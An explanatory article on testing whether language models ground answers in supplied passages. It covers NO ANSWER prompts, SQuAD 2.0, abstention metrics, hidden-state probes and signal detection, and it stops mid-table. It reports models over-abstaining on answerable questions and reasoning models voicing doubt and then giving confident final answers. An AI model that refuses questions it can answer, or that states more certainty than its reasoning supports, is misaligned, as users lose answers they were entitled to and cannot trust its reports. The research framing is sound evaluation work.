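# Using a NO ANSWER option and short answers to test whether language models answer from the supplied context

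## What the test measures and how its prompt is built

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds a passage, the system pastes it into the prompt with the user's question, and a language model writes the answer. The pasted text is the supplied context. The model also has parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can recall without the passage. Operators usually want grounding, meaning answers drawn from the supplied context and supported by it, because the context may be private, newer than the training data, or the document the user cares about.

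It is hard to tell from a correct answer whether a model used the supplied passage. Suppose the passage says that Johannes Brahms died in Vienna, and the question asks where he died. A model could answer "Vienna" from the passage or from memory. This problem is common. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a second model to sort question-passage pairs by whether the passage held enough information to answer the question. When the passage did not, leading models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time.

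These tests control what the passage contains and check whether the model's reply changes with it. The model needs a permitted way to decline, because a model that must always answer will guess when the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a guess is hard to tell from a misreading. The tests assign a fixed string, such as NO ANSWER, to declining, which is called abstention, and ask for an answer of a few words so that a program can score the reply.

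### SQuAD 2.0 and the unanswerable question

The format comes from reading-comprehension research. In the first version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that crowdworkers wrote to be impossible to answer from the paragraph. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asked for.

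One paragraph in SQuAD 2.0 mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph never gives, but the Bald Eagle Protection Act is a plausible wrong answer. Roughly half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions, from both people and systems, exactly matched a plausible wrong answer of this kind. Unanswerable questions generated by a program were much easier. The best system scored at least 15 points higher on two datasets that used them than on SQuAD 2.0.

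The type of irrelevant passage still affects how often current models abstain. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports an abstention rate of 95% with a random passage, and 74–77% when a search engine had picked passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. Testing on random passages alone is therefore likely to overstate how well a model abstains.

SQuAD 2.0 remains in use. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) includes it among five datasets for studying abstention, and the experiments in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instruct models to output "No answer" when the context lacks evidence. However, SQuAD 2.0 has weaknesses as a test of grounding. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their unanswerable questions and judged 7% of them answerable. The unanswerable questions also aren't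 paired with answerable versions. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) creates such pairs by deleting one item from a solvable puzzle, so the two versions differ only in that item.

The third weakness has worsened as models have grown. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, point out that a model may be able to answer a question from memory even when the passage doesn't support an answer. Similarly, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) left a version of Natural Questions, a set of web search queries, out of *AbstentionBench*, their collection of 20 abstention datasets, because many of the supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered without context.

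### A complete prompt

The following prompt, invented for illustration, has all the usual parts. It is "few-shot", meaning that it contains worked examples (lines 4 and 5), which a zero-shot prompt would omit.

| Line | Part | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grounding instruction | Answer the question using only the passage. |
| 2 | Limit on form | Reply with a few words and no explanation. |
| 3 | Abstention notice | The passage may not contain the answer. If it does not, reply NO ANSWER. |
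| 4 | Worked example, answered | Passage: The first Tay Bridge opened in 1878 and collapsed in 1879. Question: In which year did the bridge open? Answer: 1878 |
| 5 | Worked example, abstaining | Passage: Robert Stevenson built the Bell Rock lighthouse, which first shone in 1811. Question: Who was its first keeper? Answer: NO ANSWER |
| 6 | Supplied context | Passage: Johannes Brahms died in Vienna in 1897. |
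| 7 | Question | Question: In which city did Johannes Brahms die? |
| 8 | Answer slot | Answer: |

Line 1 makes it a mistake to give a correct answer from memory when the passage doesn't contain it, though an experimenter using a prompt without that line may want such answers. *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a more permissive prompt. It tells the model that the context may or may not help, and to reply UNANSWERABLE only if the context is unhelpful and the model does not know the answer itself. Abstention rates under this prompt therefore measure something different from abstention rates under a prompt with Line 1.

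Line 2 keeps the reply short enough to compare automatically with a reference answer, and leaves little room for the model to both decline and guess. Line 3 allows the model to abstain and specifies the words to use.

The worked examples show the format. Line 5 also shows how much evidence an answer needs, because Stevenson is a name of the right type in a relevant passage and still isn't the answer. If both examples had ordinary answers, they would imply that every question has one, which would conflict with line 3. Kim and colleagues likewise use two examples, one answered and one abstaining, and randomise their order, which is a sensible precaution in case a model simply copies the most recent answer.

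Lines 6 and 7 contain the test item. In a controlled experiment, line 6 changes while the question stays the same. Line 8 stops where the answer should begin, so the model's continuation is the answer.

### One question, five contexts

In the table below, the Brahms question is unchanged but line 6 is replaced. Each cell gives the source that the reply indicates and what remains uncertain.

| Supplied context | Reply "Vienna" | Reply naming another city | Reply "NO ANSWER" |
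|---|---|---|---|
| Answer present: "Brahms died in Vienna in 1897." | Passage or memory, with nothing to choose between them | A misreading or a false memory; the reply alone cannot separate them | Neither source; the model may have missed the sentence or been too cautious |
| No passage | Memory, or a lucky guess | False memory, or a guess | Neither source; the model may not know, or may know and obey line 1 |
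| Irrelevant passage: "Brahms's First Symphony had its premiere in Karlsruhe in 1876." | Memory, against line 1, or a guess | "Karlsruhe" points to the passage, badly used; any other city suggests a false memory or a guess | Correct under line 1; leaves open whether the model knew the fact |
| Hints only: "Brahms died in a Habsburg capital on the Danube." | Hint and memory together, or memory alone | "Budapest" also fits the hint, so it points to the passage plus a guess | A strict reading of line 1, or a failure to use the hint |
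| Edited passage: "Brahms died in Leipzig in 1897." | Memory, overriding the passage | "Leipzig" points to the passage; leaves open whether the model noticed the error | Neither source; the model may have noticed the conflict or missed the sentence |

The first row shows the ordinary use of such a system and is the least informative of the five. The edited passage separates the sources best because each source leads to a different answer. However, the answer "Leipzig" shows that the passage overrode what the model learned in training only if the model would otherwise have answered "Vienna". A model whose training data included nothing about Brahms could answer "Leipzig" without any such conflict.

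So the table needs an estimate of what the model remembers. The usual estimate is the closed-book answer, which the model gives with no context supplied. *UniKnow* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study with the permissive prompt, samples ten closed-book answers per question. It classes a question as known if at least 70% are correct and unknown if none are, and discards the rest. This is stricter than accepting a single correct answer, as other studies do, and it excludes most lucky guesses.

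The closed-book run needs its own prompt. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six models on questions with no facts supplied. When instructed to use only the supplied facts, the models scored 0.035 on token F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a permissive instruction, they scored 0.299 on the same questions. An experimenter who kept line 1 in the closed-book run would conclude that the models could answer almost nothing from memory, and would then attribute to the passage answers that the models could have given without it.

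Even a good closed-book estimate of what a model knows may not match what it recalls with a passage in front of it. *DisentQA* (2022) describes models trained to give one answer from memory and another from the passage, and the answers that should have come from memory changed with the passage. Joren and colleagues found correct replies to insufficient passages even after removing every question that the model could answer closed-book. Their explanations include yes/no questions, where a guess succeeds half the time, and passages that contain one step of the reasoning when the model remembers the next. Asking for a city instead of a yes or no removes the even odds of guessing correctly, but the model can still combine the passage with what it remembers.

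Another way to keep models from answering from memory is to ask about things they could not have learned in training. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests memory for past work in particular software environments. Without the records of that work, the best frontier model tested scored 14.1%. Because models score so low without the records, a correct answer given with the records is much better evidence that the model used them.

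### The four cases in UniKnow

UniKnow defines four cases by combining what the model knows with what the passage offers. The last column adds the reply that the strict prompt above would require.

| Case | Does the model know the answer? | Passage | Reply expected in UniKnow | Reply expected under line 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Yes | Supports a different answer | The passage's answer | The passage's answer |
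| External-only | No | Supports an answer | The passage's answer | The passage's answer |
| Parametric-only | Yes | Irrelevant | The remembered answer | NO ANSWER |
| Unknown | No | Irrelevant | Abstention | NO ANSWER |

To build the conflict case, Kim and colleagues had a language model propose a false answer of the same part of speech as the correct one, then swapped it into the original passage. The irrelevant passages were either random or the highest-ranked search results that lacked the answer. The scheme leaves out the most common situation, in which the model knows the answer and the passage agrees. This omission doesn't make it harder to separate the two sources, because when they agree, the answer could have come from either. Passages of hints do not fit neatly into any of the four cases.

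The choice of instruction matters most in the parametric-only row, where it determines whether an abstention is correct. In the earlier version of the study, Llama 3 70B with the permissive prompt abstained on 43.3% of the questions it could answer from memory but whose passage did not help. Kim and colleagues reasonably count these abstentions as errors, because their prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge. Under line 1, all of these abstentions would have been correct, and the remaining replies would have been the failures.

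### Scoring the replies

Exact match compares the reply with one or more reference answers after normalisation, which usually means lower-casing the text and stripping punctuation and articles. It equals 1 if the reply is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

- Precision P = shared words / words in the reply
- Recall R = shared words / words in the reference answer
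- Token F1 = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if there are no shared words

If the reference is "Vienna" and the reply is "Vienna, Austria", exact match is 0. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and token F1 is 2/3. On unanswerable questions, SQuAD 2.0 scores abstaining as 1 on both exact match and F1, and any other reply as 0.

The remaining measures come from five counts, which Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research, arrange in a table. Among questions that the context can answer, N1 replies are correct, N2 are wrong and N3 are abstentions. Among questions that it cannot answer, N4 replies attempt an answer and N5 abstain. With N for the total:

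- Overall accuracy = (N1 + N5) / N
- Abstention rate = (N3 + N5) / N
- Over-answering rate = N4 / (N4 + N5)
- Over-abstention rate = N3 / (N1 + N2 + N3)

Papers use different names and denominators for these metrics. Wen and colleagues define abstention recall as N5 / (N2 + N4 + N5), which counts a wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed chance to abstain. Abstention recall does not equal one minus the over-answering rate.

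Suppose two models, one eager and one cautious, each answer 100 questions, of which 60 are answerable and 40 are unanswerable. On the answerable questions, the eager model gives four inexact replies, three of which have one extra word, like "Vienna, Austria". The cautious model gives two inexact replies on those questions, and neither shares any words with the reference answer.

| Invented data | Eager model | Cautious model |
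|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct / wrong / abstained | 54 / 4 / 2 | 36 / 2 / 22 |
| Unanswerable: answered / abstained | 24 / 16 | 6 / 34 |
| Exact match, answerable questions | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Token F1, answerable questions | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Abstention rate | 18% | 56% |
| Over-answering rate | 60% | 15% |
| Over-abstention rate | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The two models have the same overall accuracy, even though the eager model invents an answer for most of the questions it should decline and the cautious model declines more than a third of the questions it should answer. The tie also depends on the proportion of unanswerable questions, which strongly affects which model scores higher. If 90 of the 100 questions were answerable and each model kept its rates, the eager model would lead by 85% to 62.5%. With an even split, the cautious model would lead by 72.5%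 to 65%.

Real results also show that an overall score can hide a large difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested the model Qwen3-4B on 744 questions, many of them mathematics problems with a missing premise. It scored 66.9% overall, with 90.6% on the answerable questions, where it never abstained, and 47.0% on the unanswerable ones. A program that abstains on everything scores 48.9 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, because that is the percentage of questions in it that are unanswerable. The best of the three systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3.

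Kim and colleagues combine the results into one reliability score, A × T + (1 − A) × C, where A is the share of questions the model attempts, T the share on which it is either correct or abstains, and C the share it answers correctly. The eager model scores 0.69 and the cautious one 0.61. The formula breaks the tie by fixing how much each type of error counts, but the right weighting for a hospital is probably different from the right one for a trivia game. Reporting the two error rates side by side lets readers apply their own weighting.

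### Recognising an abstention

All of these counts depend on the scorer being able to tell an abstention from an answer. The simplest way is to look for the exact abstention string. This is quick and works well when the model reliably produces the string, as in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), where the model was trained to write a literal "I don't know" in its answer box. A model that has only been instructed to use the string is less reliable. If it replies "The passage does not say", an exact-string scorer records a wrong answer and the over-answering rate goes up, even though the model abstained.

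A list of phrases catches more of these variants, but it also wrongly flags some answers as refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) reports that filters searching for words like "sorry" flagged a reply that began "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and went on to give advice. A list also misses refusals that use none of its phrases. Models often decline by rejecting the question's assumption, as in "Brahms never lived in Leipzig". In *DeclineCraft* (2026), such denials made up 32.4% of replies to unanswerable questions without retrieval and 13.8% with one round of retrieval.

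The third option is to have another language model judge each reply. Kirichenko and colleagues checked three judge models against human labels. All three were right 88–89% of the time, but they made different kinds of errors. GPT-4o was correct in 96% of the cases it labeled as abstentions, but it found only 77% of the real abstentions. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which they adopted, was correct in 86% of the cases it labeled as abstentions and found 83% of the real ones.

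Errors of this size can obscure the effect under study. The cautious model above abstained on 34 of 40 unanswerable questions, so its true over-answering rate was 15%. A judge that finds 77% of abstentions would find about 26, giving a measured rate of roughly 35%. The AbstentionBench judge also receives a label indicating whether abstention was the right response, with a warning that the label may be noisy. This is a questionable choice because the label could bias the judge's verdict on ambiguous replies.

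Some replies both abstain and attempt an answer. Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention and give the example of a model that says it can't answer and then supposes what the answer might be. A judge that returns a single yes/no verdict has to put such a reply in one category. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge that returns two verdicts, one on whether the reply abstains and one on whether it attempts an answer, so a mixed reply gets a yes on both. The judge's instructions add that "None", "zero" and "nowhere" can be genuine answers. Using "None" as the abstention string in the prompt would create the same ambiguity, because it could also be the correct answer to a question such as "How many of the crew survived?"

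## Telling the model it may decline to answer

The abstention notice is a single sentence, so an experimenter can measure its effect by running the same passages and questions with and without it. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, using three models fine-tuned to follow instructions: Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion). These models are now old, but later studies have reused the prompts and questions.

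### The same questions with and without the notice

The questions came from three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. For Natural Questions, the researchers paired each search query with a paragraph from the right Wikipedia article that was close in meaning to the query but not marked by annotators as containing the answer. MuSiQue questions need facts from several paragraphs, and the unanswerable ones are missing at least one of those paragraphs.

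The plain prompt only asked for an answer and gave the model no set wording for declining, so Slobodkin and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it matched one of about a dozen strings, including "N/A", "unknown" and "none of the above". A wordier refusal would have counted as an answer, so the figures for the plain prompt may slightly understate abstention.

Their main score combines both types of question. The table below separates the two types for prompts without worked examples. The abstention rates are calculated from the published overall scores, the scores on answerable questions and the number of questions of each type.

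| Model | Dataset | Abstained on unanswerable questions: plain → notice | Exact match on answerable questions: plain → notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl | SQuAD 2.0 | 23% → 87% | 88.0 → 86.2 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | Natural Questions | 3% → 81% | 65.5 → 56.3 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | MuSiQue | 4% → 67% | 66.1 → 61.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | SQuAD 2.0 | 30% → 88% | 89.0 → 87.8 |
| Flan-UL2 | Natural Questions | 8% → 78% | 53.1 → 54.3 |
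| Flan-UL2 | MuSiQue | 4% → 60% | 56.7 → 52.1 |
| OPT-IML | SQuAD 2.0 | 28% → 82% | 87.6 → 80.2 |
| OPT-IML | Natural Questions | 12% → 83% | 66.1 → 53.9 |
| OPT-IML | MuSiQue | 9% → 41% | 56.1 → 52.0 |

One sentence telling the model it may decline to answer raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 32 to 78 percentage points. Exact match on answerable questions fell by about 5 points on average, and fell most on Natural Questions.

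Exact match understates how often the models declined answerable questions, because the score doesn't fall when a model abstains on a question it would have got wrong. The published scores imply that OPT-IML, when told it could decline, abstained on about a quarter of the answerable Natural Questions items, although its exact match fell by only 12 points. Roughly half of those abstentions probably replaced wrong answers.

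AbstentionBench leaves out this version of Natural Questions, so some of the answers counted as over-answering under the plain prompt were probably correct and recalled from memory. That prompt did not forbid answering from memory.

Slobodkin and colleagues also tested prompts with two worked examples. Both examples had answers in the plain version, while one showed an abstention in the version with the notice. The pattern was mostly the same, but the examples strongly affected OPT-IML's results. After two answered examples, it abstained on only about 6% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions, down from 28% with no examples. The notice and an abstaining example together raised this to 79%, but exact match on answerable questions fell from 83.0 to 69.6. Tested separately, the notice helped more than the abstaining example.

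### The wording of the notice

Slobodkin and colleagues tried three notices on a development set of 400 questions per dataset, half of them unanswerable. The table gives overall exact match for Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, in that order.

| Notice | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'." | 85.0 / 84.0 / 82.0 | 63.0 / 60.5 / 69.0 | 59.0 / 56.0 / 46.5 |
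| "If you don't know the answer, reply 'IDK'." | 60.5 / 74.5 / 59.0 | 52.5 / 55.0 / 52.5 | 37.5 / 48.5 / 39.5 |
| "If there is no correct answer, reply 'N/A'." | 78.0 / 80.5 / 65.5 | 61.5 / 59.5 / 57.5 | 67.0 / 63.0 / 60.0 |

They used the "unanswerable" notice for SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions and the "N/A" notice for MuSiQue. These notices worked best for all three models, though some margins were tiny. Flan-UL2's one-point margin on Natural Questions amounts to four questions out of 400. The "IDK" notice came last in all nine comparisons.

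The prompts differ in both the abstention string and the condition for abstaining, so comparing them doesn't show that "IDK" is a bad string. "If you don't know the answer" makes abstaining depend on the model's knowledge, so a model that learned the answer in training can reasonably answer without using the passage. A test of grounding needs abstaining to depend on the supplied context, as it does with "Based on the passage". Even that wording gives the model no reason to decline when a passage clearly supports a false answer. To test the string, the prompts would need to differ only in that string.

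*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this, with multiple-choice questions about images that included an option to abstain. When that option was relabelled from "Unanswerable" to "The image does not provide enough information", the model's correct abstentions rose from 33.2% to 46.1% and its correct answers fell from 37.5% to 32.9%. A third label, "No listed answer is supported by the image", barely changed either figure. The paper's combined score for the second label doesn't follow from its two accuracies, so one of the three figures may be a misprint.

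### Detecting answerability in the hidden states

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have failed to detect that the answer was missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Slobodkin and colleagues looked for evidence inside the model, in its hidden states. These are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token, a token being a word or part of one. The experiment had four steps:

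1. They gave the model 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from a dataset's training set.
2. For each question they recorded the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply.
3. They trained a linear classifier, known as a probe, on these records. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and predicts "unanswerable" if the sum passes a threshold.
4. They tested the probe on new questions, and compared it with a probe trained on the model's first layer, which represents each token without its surroundings.

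They scored the probes with the F1 for the "unanswerable" label, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the probes find with the share of their "unanswerable" labels that are correct. Under the plain prompt, the last-layer probes scored 83–90 on SQuAD 2.0, 86–87 on Natural Questions and 76–78 on MuSiQue. The models' replies, scored the same way, reached only 37–46, 6–22 and 7–17 on the same three datasets.

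The first-layer probes, which scored between 15 and 48, are too weak a baseline for these scores. A program that labelled every question unanswerable would score about 67 on SQuAD 2.0, 82 on Natural Questions and 57 on MuSiQue, given the number of questions of each type. The SQuAD and MuSiQue probes score well above this, but the Natural Questions probes beat it by only 4 to 6 points. The raw scores on Natural Questions are therefore weaker evidence of an internal signal than they appear.

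Beam search gave a second sign that the models had some information about whether a question was answerable. This method of generating text keeps several candidate replies and normally outputs the most probable one. As the researchers kept more candidates, an abstention appeared among them more often, even when the top candidate was an invented answer.

A model that answers when the context doesn't contain the answer may still hold information that the answer is missing. Answering doesn't show that the model is overconfident in the way a person can be, because the plain prompt told it to answer and gave it no other option. A student who guesses under those instructions may know that it's a guess.

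### Whether the model uses the signal

The main objection to probing is that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use to produce its reply. Hidden states encode many features, such as how closely the question's wording matches the passage's, and a classifier trained on 800 examples could rely on any feature that happens to differ between the two groups.

Slobodkin and colleagues tested this by altering Flan-UL2's hidden state as it began its reply, removing everything a linear classifier could use to separate the two groups while changing the state as little as possible. On SQuAD 2.0, the F1 of the model's own abstentions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the erased information did affect the replies. But exact match on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0, which suggests some general damage. Erasing an unrelated direction would have shown how much, but they report no such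 control.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, altered the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to make the models abstain more or less often. For each layer and token position they examined, they subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones to get a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that, when added to the hidden state, did most to make the model begin its reply with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". Adding this direction strongly enough made the model abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it made the model more likely to answer even when the passage was insufficient.

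The direction could also be used to detect unanswerable questions. Its recall (the share of those questions it detected) fell by an average of 7.4% on datasets it was not derived from, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier like the one in the 2023 study. Much of what such a classifier learns therefore seems specific to the dataset it was trained on.

These interventions are good evidence that the direction controls abstention. They are weaker evidence that it represents a judgement about the passage, because Lavi and colleagues selected it for its effect on the word "unanswerable". A direction that only made the model more likely to write that word would also produce abstention in nearly every case. However, the direction's success as a detector is some evidence that it does more than this.

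### The notice across languages

Gorodissky, Sulem and Roth (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Extractive Question Answering with Unanswerable Questions*, repeated the comparison with newer models and 12 languages, pairing English questions with passages in other languages and vice versa. Every prompt included three worked examples, one of which showed an abstention, so the comparison tested whether the notice had any effect beyond that of the example.

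Telling models that they may decline to answer usually made them abstain much more often on unanswerable questions. With English questions, GPT-4o mini's abstention rate rose from 5% to 60%, Mistral-Nemo's from 13% to 61% and Aya-101's from 35% to 55%. Token F1 on answerable questions changed little for most models. Gorodissky and colleagues conclude that this notice helps models set their confidence thresholds better, rather than simply biasing them towards "unanswerable".

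Token F1 can't safely support that conclusion because it also depends on reply length. GPT-4o mini and Mistral-Nemo averaged six to nine words per reply, while most other models gave one to three. If the notice also shortened replies, the resulting rise in F1 could hide extra abstentions. In a separate count from the same study, Mistral-Nemo abstained on 24% of answerable questions and BLOOMZ on 35% when given the notice. With English passages, both models' F1 on answerable questions fell by 6 to 8 points.

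The study also estimated uncertainty from the probability that a model assigned to its own reply. For most of the models tested, the notice lowered uncertainty on the unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined. The notice may have made the models more confident that the passage lacked the answer, but uncertainty could also fall solely because the notice specifies the exact wording of the reply. Without the notice, a model that declines must divide its probability among "unknown", "not stated" and many other phrasings.

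### System prompts and newer models

In the AbstentionBench experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues put the notice in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. They told models to reply "I don't know" when there was insufficient evidence, and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified or rested on a false assumption. The prompt also included a knowledge cutoff date and rules against stereotyping, so the gain can't be credited to the notice alone.

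When told they could decline to answer, models abstained on more of the questions that called for it, and the share of their abstentions that were correct (precision) did not fall significantly. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty.

Over-abstention can rise while abstention precision stays the same. Suppose a model abstains on 50 of 100 unanswerable questions and 5 of 100 answerable ones. Its precision is 50/55, or 91%. If a new prompt raises those counts to 80 and 8, precision is still 91%, but the model now refuses 60% more answerable questions.

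Their results for reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, resemble the hidden-state findings, except that the signs of doubt were in plain text. Two such models often wrote expressions of uncertainty in their working and then gave a definite final answer.

Hasanov and colleagues used an abstention prompt as a baseline for their method, which adjusts a model's hidden states. The prompt told the model not to guess and to reply "unanswerable" when the image or text didn't provide enough information to answer the question.

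| Model | Test | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions: without → with prompt | Correct answers on answerable questions: without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | Images (UNK-VQA) | 33.2% → 93.8% | 37.5% → 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Images (UNK-VQA) | 12.6% → 16.4% | 43.4% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Mathematics | 71.0% → 82.4% | 71.3% → 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | MuSiQue | 83.3% → 90.9% | 48.3% → 36.0% |

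They call the prompt "a coarse global control", and the first row supports that description. The prompt removed 84% of LLaVA's correct answers and 91% of its wrong replies to unanswerable questions, so the model was refusing almost indiscriminately. But the image test already offered "Unanswerable" as an option, so the prompt pushed the model to use it, whereas the notice in the 2023 study introduced such an option.

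The MuSiQue row is the closest to the 2023 experiment. With no special prompt, Qwen3.5-2B abstained on 83% of unanswerable questions, while the much larger models of 2023 abstained on 4–9%. The comparison is rough because the scoring differs. When a model already abstains this often, a notice can improve its score on unanswerable questions only a little and can still lower its score on answerable ones. Here the notice raised the score on unanswerable questions by 7.6 points and lowered it on answerable ones by 12.3.

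### Revealed knowledge or greater willingness to abstain

Slobodkin and colleagues think the model already represented that the answer was missing, and that the notice allowed that information to affect its reply. But Hasanov and colleagues think their prompt made the model more cautious in general.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to tell them apart. Let H be the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and F the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

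- Sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), which measures how well the model separates the two types of question
- Criterion c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2, which is lower when the model abstains more readily

Telling the model that it may decline to answer would lower the response criterion (c) without changing sensitivity (d′) if it only made the model more willing to abstain. It would raise d′ if it made the model better at judging the passage.

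Work on other tasks suggests that prompts mostly shift the criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies these measures to refusals of unsafe requests and reaches the conclusion in its title. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written. Raising the proportion of AI-written texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion in two-thirds of the 72 comparisons, while sensitivity stayed roughly the same.

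The 2023 scores are compatible with the same explanation. With the notice, Flan-T5-xxl abstained on 87% of unanswerable SQuAD questions and, by calculation from its published scores, about 3% of answerable ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.0. Under the plain prompt, it abstained on 23% of unanswerable questions. If d′ had also been 3.0 there, the model would have wrongly abstained on less than one of the 5,928 answerable questions. The number calculated from the published scores is close to zero, but the scores are too rounded to show how close, so they can't rule out a rise in d′.

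This example also shows that the two readings are less opposed than they sound. If a model can already tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones well, getting it to abstain more often will produce many correct abstentions and few wrong ones. The probes support this account, because the notice changed the replies far more than it changed the information available in the hidden states. Adding the notice left the probes' scores almost unchanged in eight of nine cases. For example, the score for Flan-T5-xxl on SQuAD 2.0 went from 89.9 to 89.4.

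Comparing two prompts that both allow abstention avoids the problem of near-zero rates. Gorodissky and colleagues also asked models directly whether the passage contained enough information to answer. The d′ values below are calculated from their average rates.

| Model | Abstention notice: H / F | d′ | Direct question: H / F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59% / 6% | 1.78 | 89% / 29% | 1.78 |
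| Aya-101 | 60% / 7% | 1.73 | 85% / 29% | 1.59 |
| Aya-23 | 39% / 6% | 1.28 | 62% / 17% | 1.26 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 67% / 24% | 1.15 | 94% / 65% | 1.17 |
| Gemma-2 | 37% / 10% | 0.95 | 71% / 39% | 0.83 |
| BLOOMZ | 66% / 35% | 0.80 | 36% / 17% | 0.60 |

GPT-4o mini detected far more unanswerable questions when asked directly, but its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell them from answerable ones, was the same. It had become more likely to call any question unanswerable. The other models show much the same pattern, except that BLOOMZ became less likely to do so.

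A prompt can also be compared with a method that changes only the model's willingness to abstain. Hasanov and colleagues added a fixed amount to the model's score for the abstention option on every question, which makes abstention more likely without using any information about the question. On UNK-VQA, increasing this amount took LLaVA from 9.2% correct answers and 88.4% correct abstentions to 0.8% and 99.2%. The abstention prompt's result, 6.1% and 93.8%, falls almost on the line between them, so the prompt did little better than adding a fixed amount to the score.

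Their other image benchmark, MM-UPD, pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly, so a model that abstains on everything scores zero. When the unanswerable version lacked only the correct option, the score was 37.7% with the prompt and 37.6% with the best fixed amount. When none of the options fitted the question, the scores were 50.5% and 43.5%. The prompt made abstention more selective in that second case, perhaps because a set of options that makes no sense is easier to notice than one missing answer.

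## Worked examples and question wording that point to the passage

Besides adding an abstention notice, an experimenter can reword the question to ask about the passage, or show the model solved examples whose answers come from the passage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, tried both methods on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and the much smaller Llama 2 7B Chat.

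Their first task used passages that contradict what the model remembers. They took passages from Natural Questions, replaced the correct answer with another name of the same type, and kept only the questions the model answered correctly without a passage. This left 2,773 questions for text-davinci-003. They repeated the test on Re-TACRED, a relation-extraction dataset, where the model picks the relationship between two people or organisations from a list.

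The second task included passages that do not answer the question. It used RealTime QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about recent news, each with documents from a web search. Zhou and colleagues added "I don't know" to the choices and relabelled the questions, which gave 63 answerable and 50 unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable ones are easy to spot. For example, a question about which African country the runner Mo Farah was trafficked from is paired with a biographical note about a gas campaigner. Zhou and colleagues avoided SQuAD 2.0 because its unanswerable questions are written to confuse, so the abstention rates they report are probably higher than the same prompts would produce with passages that come close to answering the question.

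### Five wordings of one question

The table shows their prompts on one question from the first task, with the passage cut to its key sentence. The edited passage names Bosco where the original named Lady Gaga. The replies are from text-davinci-003.

| Wording | Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The show was headlined by Bosco. Q: who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51? A: | Lady Gaga |
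| Given text | The show was headlined by Bosco. Q: who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51 based on the given text? A: | Lady Gaga |
| Instruction | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. The show was headlined by Bosco. Q: who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51? A: | Lady Gaga |
| Opinion | Bob said, "The show was headlined by Bosco." Q: who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51 in Bob's opinion? A: | Bosco |
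| Opinion and instruction | The instruction above, followed by the opinion prompt | Bosco |

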